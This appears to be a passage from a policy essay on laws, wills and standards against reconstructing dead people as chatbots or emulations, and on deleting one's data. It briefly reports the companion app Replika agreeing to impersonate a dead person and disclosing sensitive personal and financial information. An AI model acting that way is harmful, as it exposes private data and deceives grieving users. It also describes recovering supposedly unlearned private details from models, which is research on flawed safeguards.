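A data center can hold the same number of minds whether or not any of them has lived before. Someone who wants to cause suffering, no matter whose, could fill it with newly designed minds or copies of a living volunteer, and would need only one file to start. The numbers in the table would therefore stay the same even if cryonics organisations destroyed every patient but one and every family deleted its dead relatives' messages.

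The dead matter more to people who want a particular victim, such as avengers. Those survey respondents who want a hell for evil people would presumably want it to hold the most notorious offenders, many of whom are dead. Most of the copies, however, would be innocent likenesses. An AI that simulated history would also need the dead, or something close to them.

The dead could also be at greater risk of abuse in the early years. If scanning is the first method that reliably produces a digital mind capable of feeling, every early victim will be a copy of a real person. Once designers could make such minds from scratch, a sadist would no longer need to scan a real person's brain.

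A ban on reconstructing the dead would therefore do little to reduce the total suffering that a malicious holder could cause. It could still make a great difference to the people it covered, because it might keep them from being the ones who suffer.

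## Wills, laws and standards that forbid reconstruction

A ban protects people only if somebody can invoke it, and the person with the most at stake will be dead. A do-not-reconstruct directive is meant to get around this by letting people record, while they are alive, that nobody may use their traces to build a reconstruction. Authors have tried something similar with their manuscripts, with mixed results. Franz Kafka asked a friend to burn his unfinished novels, but the friend published them. A steamroller crushed the hard disk that held Terry Pratchett's unfinished novels, as he had wished.

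Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023) propose in *Governing ghostbots* that a refusal of reconstruction in a will be legally binding. Haneman (2025) proposes in *The Law of Digital Resurrection* that companies delete the data a reconstruction needs. The industry has its own proposal, the Digital Likeness Directive, which StoryFile's *Authentic Interactions Launches Digital Likeness Directive* presents as an open standard that any platform can adopt.

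| | "Do not bot me" clause | Right of deletion | Digital Likeness Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke it | Anyone, through a will or a platform's settings | A fiduciary acting for the dead person | Anyone alive; after death, a chosen steward, the executor, close relatives or the owner of likeness rights |
| Against whom | Companies that build griefbots, even if relatives want one | Technology companies that hold the data | Platforms that have adopted the standard |
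| For how long | No expiry date proposed | A twelve-month period | A refusal continues after death; permission lasts 25 years after death by default |
| Remedy | Civil and possibly criminal penalties | Deletion | Removal, unless the platform shows permission within 14 days |

### The "do not bot me" clause

Courts enforce people's wishes about who inherits their house, but in most legal systems people have no such say over their data. Harbinja and colleagues propose letting people write "do not bot me" in their wills, or choose it in the settings that some platforms already offer for accounts after death. A company would have to search a register of refusals before building a griefbot for a customer. If someone had also asked a platform to delete their data, proof of death could start the deletion automatically, before any relative could overrule the request.

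Only a contrary public interest would override the refusal. Harbinja and colleagues have in mind history, truth and free expression, but they don't settle how much weight each should get.

The clause would make a wish about data more binding than a wish about the body, since the law generally lets executors ignore a request for cremation. The difference has some justification, because somebody has to deal with a body within days and pay for it, whereas a refusal to be reconstructed requires nobody to do anything. But the refusal does disadvantage living people, such as a widower who wants a griefbot.

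The register also has a gap, because it binds only companies that build griefbots to order. Most of the mourners whom Li and Lan interviewed in China had made their griefbots with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and Igor Kiriluk's circle built his reconstruction without a griefbot company. A law would also have to cover the makers of general-purpose chatbots, who may not know that a user's "grandma" was a real person.

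### Haneman's right of deletion

Haneman would regulate the data instead of the reconstruction. She thinks existing law probably deals well enough with commercial uses, such as an unauthorized advertisement, so her proposal mainly addresses private ones.

Peacock's *When the Dead Text Back* explains the American law that she wants to improve. Many states have adopted a model act that governs who may manage a dead person's online accounts. If the person named someone through the platform's own tool, that choice comes first. Otherwise the will or other estate documents apply, and if there are none, the company's terms of service do. Most Americans die without a will, so the company's terms often apply. Women, Black and multiracial Americans, and people on lower incomes are among the least likely to have left documents. The act does not require platforms to offer permanent deletion.

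Under Haneman's proposal, a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for the dead person) could demand that the person's data be deleted, whatever the terms of service. The proposal's twelve-month timeframe is a compromise between the dead person's interests and society's. Peacock adds that many companies now keep dead users' data much longer than they need it, and that a legal right would force them to plan what to do with it.

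This approach is attractive partly because nobody has to find a griefbot or prove whom it resembles. It also covers text messages, which copyright law often doesn't protect. But the remedy is blunt, since a woman may want her family to keep her emails and object only to a chatbot that writes new ones. The right also depends on having a fiduciary, and families often don't seek a court-appointed administrator when there is little to inherit. Some of the people Haneman wants to help might therefore have nobody entitled to make the request.

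### The Digital Likeness Directive

StoryFile admits that readers have reason to distrust its ethical standard, because the company profits from making the digital recreations of people that the standard regulates. It promises to hand control of the standard to a neutral foundation as more platforms join.

The simplest directive is one sentence, "do not recreate me". It takes effect while the person is alive and binds their heirs after death. People can also give partial permission. A man might allow text and voice but not video, and only for his family. He might also allow the use of his published books but not his private emails, and exclude politics and religion as topics. He can name a steward, who may later narrow these permissions or shut the recreation down, but not widen them.

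The standard distinguishes most sharply between replaying what someone recorded and generating new speech in their voice. StoryFile calls the first "a photograph that answers" and compares the second to writing in someone's name when they can no longer object. The distinction is sensible because a replay can't invent anything, but it also favors StoryFile, whose interactive recordings are replays.

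When someone with standing complains, the platform has 14 days to show valid permission or take the recreation down. This also protects people who left no directive, if somebody objects. Drew Crecente would still have had to discover the chatbot himself, but he could then have used this procedure with an identity card, his daughter's death certificate and a sworn declaration, instead of relying on his brother's following on X.

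If there is no directive and no executor, authority passes to the spouse or partner, then to a majority of the adult children, then to parents and finally to siblings. An objection from a relative of equal or higher rank suspends the decision until the family or a court resolves the dispute. StoryFile doesn't specify whether a chatbot that is already online stays up in the meantime. If it does, a mother's objection could keep a father's chatbot online for months after their son asks to have it removed.

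The standard is voluntary, which is its greatest weakness. A platform that ignores valid complaints loses its place on a public list of adopters, and could face a lawsuit for false advertising if it still claims to comply. StoryFile compares this to the security standards for payment cards, but a shop that breaks those standards risks losing the ability to take cards, and nobody has comparable power over a chatbot site. StoryFile hopes that insurers, corporate customers and suppliers of AI models will eventually require compliance.

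### American laws on replicas of the dead

New York and California both treat a dead celebrity's likeness as property that heirs can own and license. California's right lasts 70 years and used to have a large exception for expressive works, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. In 2024, California's *AB 1836* extended the right to digital replicas. According to Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, anyone who produces, distributes or makes available such a replica in a film or sound recording without permission can owe the injured party $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

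This might give Robin Williams's children a claim over some of the Sora videos. But satire and parody are exempt, and the children would first have to find out who made the videos.

New York's law took effect in 2021 and protects people for 40 years after death. Originally, a producer could avoid liability for a replica by stating clearly in the credits that it was unauthorized. Amendments that took effect on December 11, 2025 removed that defense, according to the law firm MSK. The Arizona judges later concluded, similarly, that no disclaimer could fix the problems with the Pelkey video.

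Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), anyone who knowingly uses an unauthorized replica of a dead performer in a film, recording or live concert owes at least $2,000, plus any profits. A service that offers the work must remove it as soon as feasible after the rights holder complains.

The act has broad exemptions, including one for "any political campaign". A party in New York could therefore recreate a dead politician to campaign for it, as Golkar did with Suharto. A film may also portray a dead performer as herself and fictionalize some details, but a concert may not.

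The laws in both states require consent from whoever owns the rights, even if the dead person would have refused. SKF got this kind of consent from Greta Garbo's family. A singer who doesn't want to be made to perform after her death has to plan for that, for instance by leaving her rights to a trust with instructions to refuse every offer. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* cites Robin Williams as one of the wealthy celebrities who made such plans, and points out that few other people can afford to. In New York, if a performer has neither transferred her rights nor left close relatives, the rights end when she dies and anyone may use her likeness.

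Most people have no such rights to leave. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California's law covers people whose likeness had commercial value when they died. New York's law does the same. Both also cover people whose likeness became valuable because they died, so the victim of a notorious murder might qualify. Louisiana's 2022 law covers more people but fewer uses. *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) explains that it lets people block commercial use of an identity for 50 years after death. None of these laws forbids a neighbor from building a chatbot of a dead woman for his own amusement.

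### The NO FAKES bill

The federal NO FAKES bill would give every individual a right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026. People and companies that produce or distribute unauthorized replicas would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The right would pass to heirs and end no later than 70 years after death (IPWatchdog, *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, 2026).

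The renewal rules would disadvantage people who don't want to be recreated after death. In the version introduced in the House, described in PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the right initially lasts ten years after death. Heirs can renew it for five years at a time, but only by showing recent authorized public use. Suppose two actors die in 2026. One actor's children regularly license his replica and could keep control of it until 2096. The other's children respect his wish never to appear again, so they have no authorized use to show and lose the right in 2036, after which anyone could make a replica of him.

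The bill also concerns voices and visual likenesses, so it would probably not cover griefbots that only write text, which are the most common and cheapest kind. Jennifer Crecente's chatbot replied in text under a real yearbook photograph, and Kiriluk's writes messages in his style.

### Europe and China

The Danish government proposed in 2025 to amend copyright law so that anyone, not just performers, could object to realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body. The protection would last for 50 years after death. Like NO FAKES, it would help ordinary people against convincing videos but do little about imitations in text.

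France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic lets people leave instructions on whether to keep, delete or pass on their personal data after death, and name someone to carry them out. A company's terms of use can't remove this right, which makes French law stronger on this point than the American model act. But the instructions concern data, so a man who orders a platform to delete his videos has not clearly forbidden a fan to make a chatbot from copies saved earlier.

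China gives more power to relatives. Its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, as Harbinja and colleagues note, lets them access, correct and delete a dead person's information, unless that person arranged otherwise. Under rules on synthetic media that took effect in 2023, services that alter faces or voices must also tell users to get the consent of the person depicted, which a dead person can't give. Relatives can use their powers under the 2021 law against a stranger's chatbot, but the dead person has little protection if the relatives build one themselves.

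The European Union's general data protection law does not cover the dead and leaves each member state to decide. Harbinja and colleagues think heirs in Italy might be able to have an entire griefbot deleted. In the United Kingdom, relatives have no remedy under privacy, data protection or defamation law, even if the griefbot lies about the dead person.

The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes, which it defines as content resembling "existing persons". Harbinja and colleagues thought that the same words in the 2021 draft covered imitations of the dead. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) cites the definition as an example of AI law leaving out the dead. Even if the definition covers the dead, the labelling rule only requires that viewers be told a video is artificial and doesn't stop anyone from making it.

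### What people want

In August 2023 the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki surveyed 222 American adults about a fictional woman in her twenties, Catherine, who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends are considering a service that would use her texts, photographs and recordings to recreate her as a "virtual android". Respondents first judged whether this was socially acceptable if nobody knew what Catherine had wanted, and then if her parents agreed. They also imagined being Catherine or one of her parents. Finally, Iwasaki told a random half of them that Catherine had agreed while alive, and the other half that she had refused.

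| Situation | In favor | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes are unknown | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents agree | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| Catherine had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| The respondent is Catherine | 27.9% | 13.5% | 58.6% |
| The respondent is her parent | 16.7% | 17.1% | 66.2% |

Catherine's own wishes made by far the biggest difference. Her parents' consent persuaded relatively few people, although many laws and StoryFile's standard let families decide when the dead person left no instructions.

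Iwasaki also used the answers to compare two default rules. An opt-out rule allows the reconstruction of anyone who hasn't refused, and an opt-in rule allows it only for people who have agreed. The choice matters because recording a wish takes effort, and people with mild preferences won't bother. In the survey, 59% of people objected to their own reconstruction and 28% would like it. If only a third of each group recorded their wishes, an opt-out rule would leave about 39 people in 100 open to a reconstruction they didn't want, while an opt-in rule would deny about 19 in 100 a reconstruction they would have liked. Iwasaki tentatively favors opt-in, whereas the "do not bot me" clause is an opt-out.

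People seem to neglect this kind of paperwork. Harbinja and colleagues cite research by Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack, who found that users say they want to protect or delete their data after death but rarely use the tools platforms provide.

Iwasaki leaves the mourners out of the calculation by assuming that relatives would seldom gain much from a reconstruction the dead person didn't want. But many griefbot users say that theirs helped them, and few can have known what the dead person would have thought. The survey was also small, used a single story, and excluded the 35% of people who failed a comprehension question. An android ordered by friends may sound stranger than a chatbot that a husband uses at home.

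That may be why a nationwide American survey, reported in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, found broad support for family-controlled memorials and educational uses. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. The paper proposes that probate courts, which deal with wills, presume that families may make memorial and educational recreations and that any other recreation requires the dead person's explicit consent. Anyone could challenge the presumption with evidence of what the person wanted. Under this rule, Jang Ji-Sun could have met a simulation of her daughter, but Yehuda Barkan's family could not have let an advertiser use him to sell hamburgers unless he had agreed.

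### Who would ignore a refusal

A directive works best against a company that can be identified and located and has something to lose, and does much less to stop a stranger using a downloaded model under a false name. Harbinja and colleagues doubt that European regulators would put much effort into enforcing even the labeling rule against griefbots on foreign servers, given their poor record with spam email. They also note that platforms cannot automatically recognise death certificates from other countries, so a person's refusal to be reconstructed might fail for lack of proof that they had died.

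Governments may have the strongest motive to disobey these rules. The security blogger flyingpenguin objects to Haneman's proposal that a good enough model of a dead intelligence officer, diplomat or commander would preserve decades of knowledge. The blogger argues that states would keep such models whatever the family or international law required. This overrates current technology, since an imitation can't recover a secret that left no trace, but it is a fair prediction about any government that obtained a brain emulation.

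Even companies willing to obey a refusal have to know whom a chatbot depicts. StoryFile's index of refusals stores protected details such as names and dates of birth, and nobody can search it by face or voice, so a chatbot called "Grandpa Joe" will probably not match any entry. A searchable collection of faces would catch more of these chatbots, but StoryFile deliberately left it out because it could be used for surveillance.

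A determined relative can also switch within minutes from a company that honors a refusal to a competitor that doesn't. In preliminary tests by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while the companion app Replika agreed and also disclosed sensitive personal and financial information.

All of these protections weaken over time. The likeness rights of a New Yorker who dies in 2026 expire in 2066, which may be about when human brains can first be emulated. Even before they expire, the likeness laws would hardly apply to an emulation. An owner could run 10,000 copies of a dead lawyer to draft contracts without showing her face or using her voice, and so without making what these laws call a digital replica. The "do not bot me" clause has no expiry date, but someone would still have to keep the register and enforce the clause.

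Relatives can get around a directive that forbids reconstruction. A son who has his mother's phone can use her messages to build a griefbot for himself, whatever she wrote in her will, and nobody else may ever know. Bartholomew argues that a right to be left dead should be narrow and yield to the interests of the living. That seems right for some private uses. If an inspector deleted a widower's chatbot of his wife, it would certainly distress him, but Epicurus would deny that it could spare her any harm. The widower's claim to keep the chatbot is weaker if he publishes it or sells access to it.

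### The case for refusing anyway

Many of those who make today's recreations could be made to obey a ban on reconstruction. OpenAI, Character.AI, SKF and Israeli television producers are all easy to find, and none of them set out to defy a dead person's written instructions. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. If it had been required to check a register of refusals first, people without a famous estate could have had the same protection.

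A written refusal also makes it harder for others to claim they didn't know what the person wanted. A company that finds a refusal in a register can't tell itself that the person might have enjoyed the video, as Sora's users could with a dead comedian. The refusal also gives a court better evidence when it has to decide whether an infringement was deliberate. In Iwasaki's survey, fewer than 3% of respondents accepted a recreation that the dead woman had refused, so a company that depends on customers' goodwill would have to take refusals seriously even where no law applied.

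Directives can also settle family arguments. Two sisters who disagree about a griefbot of their father usually argue about what he would have wanted, and each remembers the remarks that support her. One sentence from him could end the argument, and it might also spare the sister who objects from seeming indifferent to the other's grief.

These benefits don't depend on whether the dead can be harmed. Living people worry about what others will do with their voices and messages, and they can worry less if they expect others to respect their wishes. Even a follower of Epicurus, who believes the dead can't be harmed, could support enforcing directives for that reason, as he might support enforcing wills. But the reassurance has to be honest. A refusal restrains only people who would respect it, so someone who believes a form will protect her from a tyrant in 2400 has been misled.

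These forms are designed for imitations, so their wording needs care. StoryFile's standard lets people choose among formats, audiences, source materials and topics, but has no setting for whether the reconstruction can feel or would be the person living again. A woman who files "do not recreate me" to keep herself out of advertisements may not mean to refuse a doctor who could bring her back. If she has also paid for cryonics, her two instructions seem to conflict, and whoever finds them will have to guess which one she meant.

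## What deleting a person's data can and cannot prevent

People who don't trust future holders of their data to respect a refusal to be reconstructed can try to leave no usable data behind. Suppose Ruth, a retired bookkeeper in Sacramento, wants to do this. She has three children, thirty years of emails, a drawer of diaries and an old account on a gardening forum under a made-up name.

### A preservation plan in reverse

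Turchin's *Digital Immortality* (2018) contains the most useful checklist for Ruth, although its aim is the opposite of hers. It lists what people should collect so that a future AI can rebuild them. The shortest version has four steps: store a DNA sample, write a memoir, record important conversations, and archive old papers and everything on Facebook. A longer plan adds personality tests, an uncensored transcript of one's thoughts, interviews with friends, brain recordings and drawings.

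Most items in the longer plan exist only if somebody creates them, so Ruth can avoid leaving them by doing nothing. Neglect will also destroy some of what she already has. Turchin warns that hard drives fail, discs decay and cloud companies delete files after a customer dies and the payments stop. He therefore recommends keeping several copies in different places, including on websites that others archive automatically and on long-lasting discs in a buried box. He would even keep broken drives, because he expects a future AI to be able to read them, so Ruth should crush hers.

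If Ruth has limited time, she should start by deleting whatever best predicts how she in particular would behave. Turchin thinks a reconstruction gains little from facts that are true of nearly everyone or from random details, such as which news story someone read on a given day. By that standard, her diaries matter far more than her electricity bills.

### Who can delete what

| Trace | Who can delete it | What is likely to remain |
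|---|---|---|
| Ruth's devices, diaries and letters | Ruth, or her executor after her death | Little, if someone physically destroys them |
| Email and social media accounts | The company, at Ruth's request | Backups for a time, and anything other people saved |
| Data brokers' files | The broker, at Ruth's request | Public records |
| Messages and photographs on other people's phones | Each of those people | Whatever they want to keep |
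| Newspapers, court files and web archives | The publisher or archive | Most of it |
| Trained AI models | The developer | Possibly some facts, and any copies of the model that others have downloaded |
| DNA | Ruth or a testing company, for her own samples | Half of her DNA in each child |
| Other people's memories | Nobody | Whatever they remember |

Ruth should make her deletion requests while she is alive, because Haneman's proposal to let a fiduciary make them for her is not yet law. California's DROP platform sends one request to more than 650 data brokers, companies that sell information people didn't give them directly, but Ruth must first prove that she lives in the state. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, explains that the platform turns her email address and phone number into a code. Brokers encode their own records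 the same way and look for matches. They must delete matching records on a 45-day cycle, including any information they collect again later. If the details match several people, a broker may keep the data but can't sell it.

According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), at least 100 brokers had deleted information about 70% of users by early October. In November, Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reported an average of more than 200 deletions per user. This is a success for privacy, but an old address and a list of purchases reveal little about how Ruth thinks or talks.

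Ruth's messages reveal much more, and the people she wrote to have copies. She may not need to contact all of them. In the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, at least half of the 4,637 conversations had five messages or fewer, while the longest had 10,004. Ruth could concentrate on the few people she writes to most, but they also have the most reason to keep her messages.

Deleting only old messages may not help much. Guo and colleagues gave one of their imitations more and more of a volunteer's message history, starting with the most recent year. Its replies became more like the volunteer's until it had about eight years of messages, then stopped improving. The test used one volunteer and a small language model, but it suggests that Ruth's recent messages matter more than her emails from the 1990s.

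Ruth's gardening posts don't carry her name, but AI agents may still be able to identify her from them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. After the researchers removed the identifying details, the agents correctly named 226 users and wrongly named 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. The researchers warn that these users are easier to identify than most because they had never tried to hide, but Ruth should still delete her posts while she has the password.

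Ruth also can't control the DNA her children carry. Each child inherits a random half of hers, so three children together carry an average of 87.5% of it, or 1 − (1/2)^3. A builder would still have to work out which parts of the children's DNA came from their father. DNA contains no memories, and an identical twin has all of a person's DNA without being that person. Ruth's DNA would be useful mainly to someone who wanted to simulate her life from birth.

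Deletion can succeed when one group controls everything. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their data, and the language model they used is no longer available, so even they can't run that imitation again. Turchin and Sitelew listed 25 attempts to imitate particular people. Of the 19 that weren't open source, they judged that 12 were already lost or would probably disappear when their creators died. All six open-source projects survived, at least as training data. Published material therefore poses the greatest risk to Ruth.

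### Removing a person from a trained model

Companies may have trained language models on Ruth's gardening posts before she deleted them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but this is far too expensive for every request. Some cheaper methods filter users' questions or the model's answers, which leaves the information inside the model. Others train the model further so that it stops giving unwanted answers.

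Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five ways of using further training to make a language model forget private information. They trained a model to memorise the year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then tried to make it forget some of these details. After one of the methods, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the extra training had hidden the information without erasing it. With full access to the model's internal workings, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

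Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, but someone using a company's chatbot doesn't. Ruth's details are also probably harder to recover than the invented details, because the researchers deliberately made the model memorise the invented ones. In 2025, other researchers published a technique for recovering general knowledge, but it hardly worked on the private details, so a method's success with one kind of information is weak evidence that it will work on another.

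Attackers may not need full access. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that a model can appear to have forgotten something when asked directly but still reveal it when someone words the question differently. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests of models that process images couldn't distinguish forgetting a subject from forgetting particular examples of it. They retested existing methods and found that the forgetting often failed to generalise. A model might therefore stop recognising Ruth in the photographs used for unlearning but still recognise her in others.

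A person's sense of humour is harder to remove from a model than their postcode, because nobody can list all the data that reveal it or check that it has gone. Even perfect unlearning would not stop the person's children from making a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, because they could paste the person's emails into a prompt. This works even if the model was never trained on data about that person.

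### How little an imitation needs

Turchin has published an imitation of himself, which he calls a sideload. After about a month's work, he had a file of key facts of about 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a memory file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly from his diaries. He estimates that the sideload gets 70% of facts right, captures 20% of his manner and has almost no original insights. It contains about a tenth of the memories he could write down.

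Guo and colleagues' volunteer produced about as many tokens as those files contain just by chatting for ten years. Turchin and Sitelew suggest that beginners start with 100 facts, and say people can make a rougher sideload of a friend from chat logs and what they know about the friend. For some of Manning and colleagues' participants, a short description was enough.

A model can invent a personality from less than that. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that age, gender and occupation were enough to produce a distinctive character. Ruth's death notice will probably include all three. More detail mainly helped to tell similar characters apart, so a builder with only the death notice would get a plausible retired bookkeeper who might not be much like Ruth.

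Models can also infer a lot from a small sample of someone's own words. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* describes research led by Aidan Wright in which widely available models judged people's personalities at least as accurately as those closest to them did. *LEX-EC* (2026) cautions that accuracy varies greatly with the kind and amount of text. It adds that many earlier studies combined several messages from each person, so researchers know less about how accurate models are with very short texts.

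Copying someone's writing style seems harder than judging their personality. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models struggled to reproduce an ordinary person's style from a few writing samples, though newer models may do better. Personality is probably easier to judge because many people share Ruth's degree of shyness or curiosity, and a model can draw on what it has learned about all of them.

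Deletion would therefore make an imitation of Ruth less accurate without preventing it, which could be worse for her reputation. When a model lacks facts about a person, it fills the gaps with stereotypes. Turchin found that his sideload, despite its long files about him, was more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented memories of vulgar acts. He blames the model's assumptions about people of his age and nationality. If Ruth destroys her letters, her children will find it harder to disprove a stranger's chatbot that misrepresents her in the same way.

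### What a faithful reconstruction would need

A reconstruction close enough to count as Ruth herself might need far more data than she will leave. Turchin estimates that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 10^16 bytes. Everything a person says and does in 70 years comes to about two terabytes, or 1/5,000 of that. He concludes that nobody could work out a brain's full wiring from behavior alone.

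He still thinks traces might be enough, because he doesn't require a perfect copy. He proposes collecting about a gigabyte of data per person, and suggests that ten megabytes, or about 10,000 pages, could hold most of what is distinctive and important about them. Nobody has tested either figure, and the people who would have to judge the result disagree about what makes someone the same person.

Deleting her data can protect Ruth only if a faithful reconstruction needs more than a short description of her but doesn't need her brain's wiring. If it needs the wiring, she is safe whatever data she leaves, as long as nobody preserves her brain. If a short description is enough, she can't delete enough to be safe. Suppose instead that a reconstruction needs ten megabytes of useful text and Ruth would leave 12, seven of which exist only on her own devices. If she destroys those seven, a builder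 has five and fails. But if she has the only copy of just one megabyte, destroying it leaves 11, which is still enough.

Deletion therefore protects best against faithful reconstruction, which nobody can yet do, and protects little against the chatbots that anyone can make today. Ruth could still reasonably think deletion worthwhile, because a chatbot that feels nothing might embarrass her family, but only a faithful reconstruction could make her suffer. Deletion also has an advantage over refusing revival, because hostile revivers can ignore a refusal but can't use data that no longer exist.

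Turchin and Sitelew doubt that destroying their data protects people who fear being tortured by a future AI. They expect someone to model these people anyway, and point out that a person in pain is still in pain after forgetting a childhood memory. This is a good objection if Ruth wants to prevent suffering, since a badly remembered version of her could suffer as much as an exact one. It is weaker if she wants to avoid suffering herself. On Parfit's view, the fewer of her memories and traits the victim has, the less reason she has to fear its pain as her own. But the victim would have to lack far more than one memory before that was much comfort to her.

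### What deletion costs

If Ruth deleted her data, the most certain harm would be to her children. They would permanently lose her voice messages, jokes and account of their childhood. They might also need some of her records to trace an inherited disease or settle a dispute over her will. Her children would feel the loss as soon as they looked for something she had deleted, even if the harm she fears never happened.

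She could reduce the loss by deleting selectively. Family photographs mean a lot to her children but reveal little about how she thinks, so she could keep those and destroy her diaries and long chat histories. But a few pictures and a recording of her voice are enough for someone to make a convincing video of her. What she should keep depends on whether she is more afraid of appearing in a fake advertisement or of being brought back to life.

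Deletion would also deprive historians of evidence. Those who study everyday life depend on papers that their owners thought unimportant, such as a bookkeeper's emails. If millions of people deleted theirs, the surviving record would mostly describe those who wanted to be remembered. A minister who says he fears hostile revival may mainly want to hide evidence from an inquiry, so the law shouldn't let public officials destroy official records on that ground.

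Finally, if Ruth deletes her data to protect herself from a torturer, she also gives up the chance of a kind revival among friends, which she might want. Turchin puts the chance that a benevolent AI could and would rebuild people from their traces at about one in 64, before allowing for the risk that the data don't survive. He lists six conditions and gives each an even chance of being true. The figure reflects how little anyone knows about the conditions, so Ruth can't use it to judge whether the chance is worth keeping.

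### Encryption, delay and custodians

Ruth could lock her archive, delay access to it or entrust it to someone instead of destroying it or leaving it open. These three measures wouldn't affect the copies other people hold.

Encryption lets Ruth use the archive while she is alive. If she never tells anyone the password, nobody can read the archive after she dies without breaking the encryption. Turchin advises people who hope for revival to encrypt their secrets with a password that a future AI could break. Ruth should instead choose one that is as hard to break as possible. But someone could copy the encrypted files now and wait decades for better ways to break them, so she should destroy anything that nobody must ever read.

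Archives sometimes seal private papers for decades to spare living people embarrassment. This would serve Ruth badly, because it would preserve a complete, well-organised record of her until builders might be able to do much more with it. She would do better to let her children keep her letters for the rest of their lives and have an executor burn them afterwards. This works only if nobody copies the letters in the meantime.

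A trusted custodian can use judgment, for example by giving a doctor the family's medical history and refusing an advertiser. But custodians can also ignore their instructions, as Kafka's friend did, or lose control of the archive to a thief or a court. Ruth could reduce the risk by dividing the password among five people so that any three of them can open the archive together. If each has an independent 10% chance of betraying her, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. The family would still lose the archive if three or more custodians lost their parts. If each has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance of losing the archive is about 16%, compared with 30% for a single custodian.

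These figures depend on the custodians acting independently. If Ruth chooses her three children and two strangers, the children may all want to hear her voice again after the funeral, and they can open the archive without the strangers.
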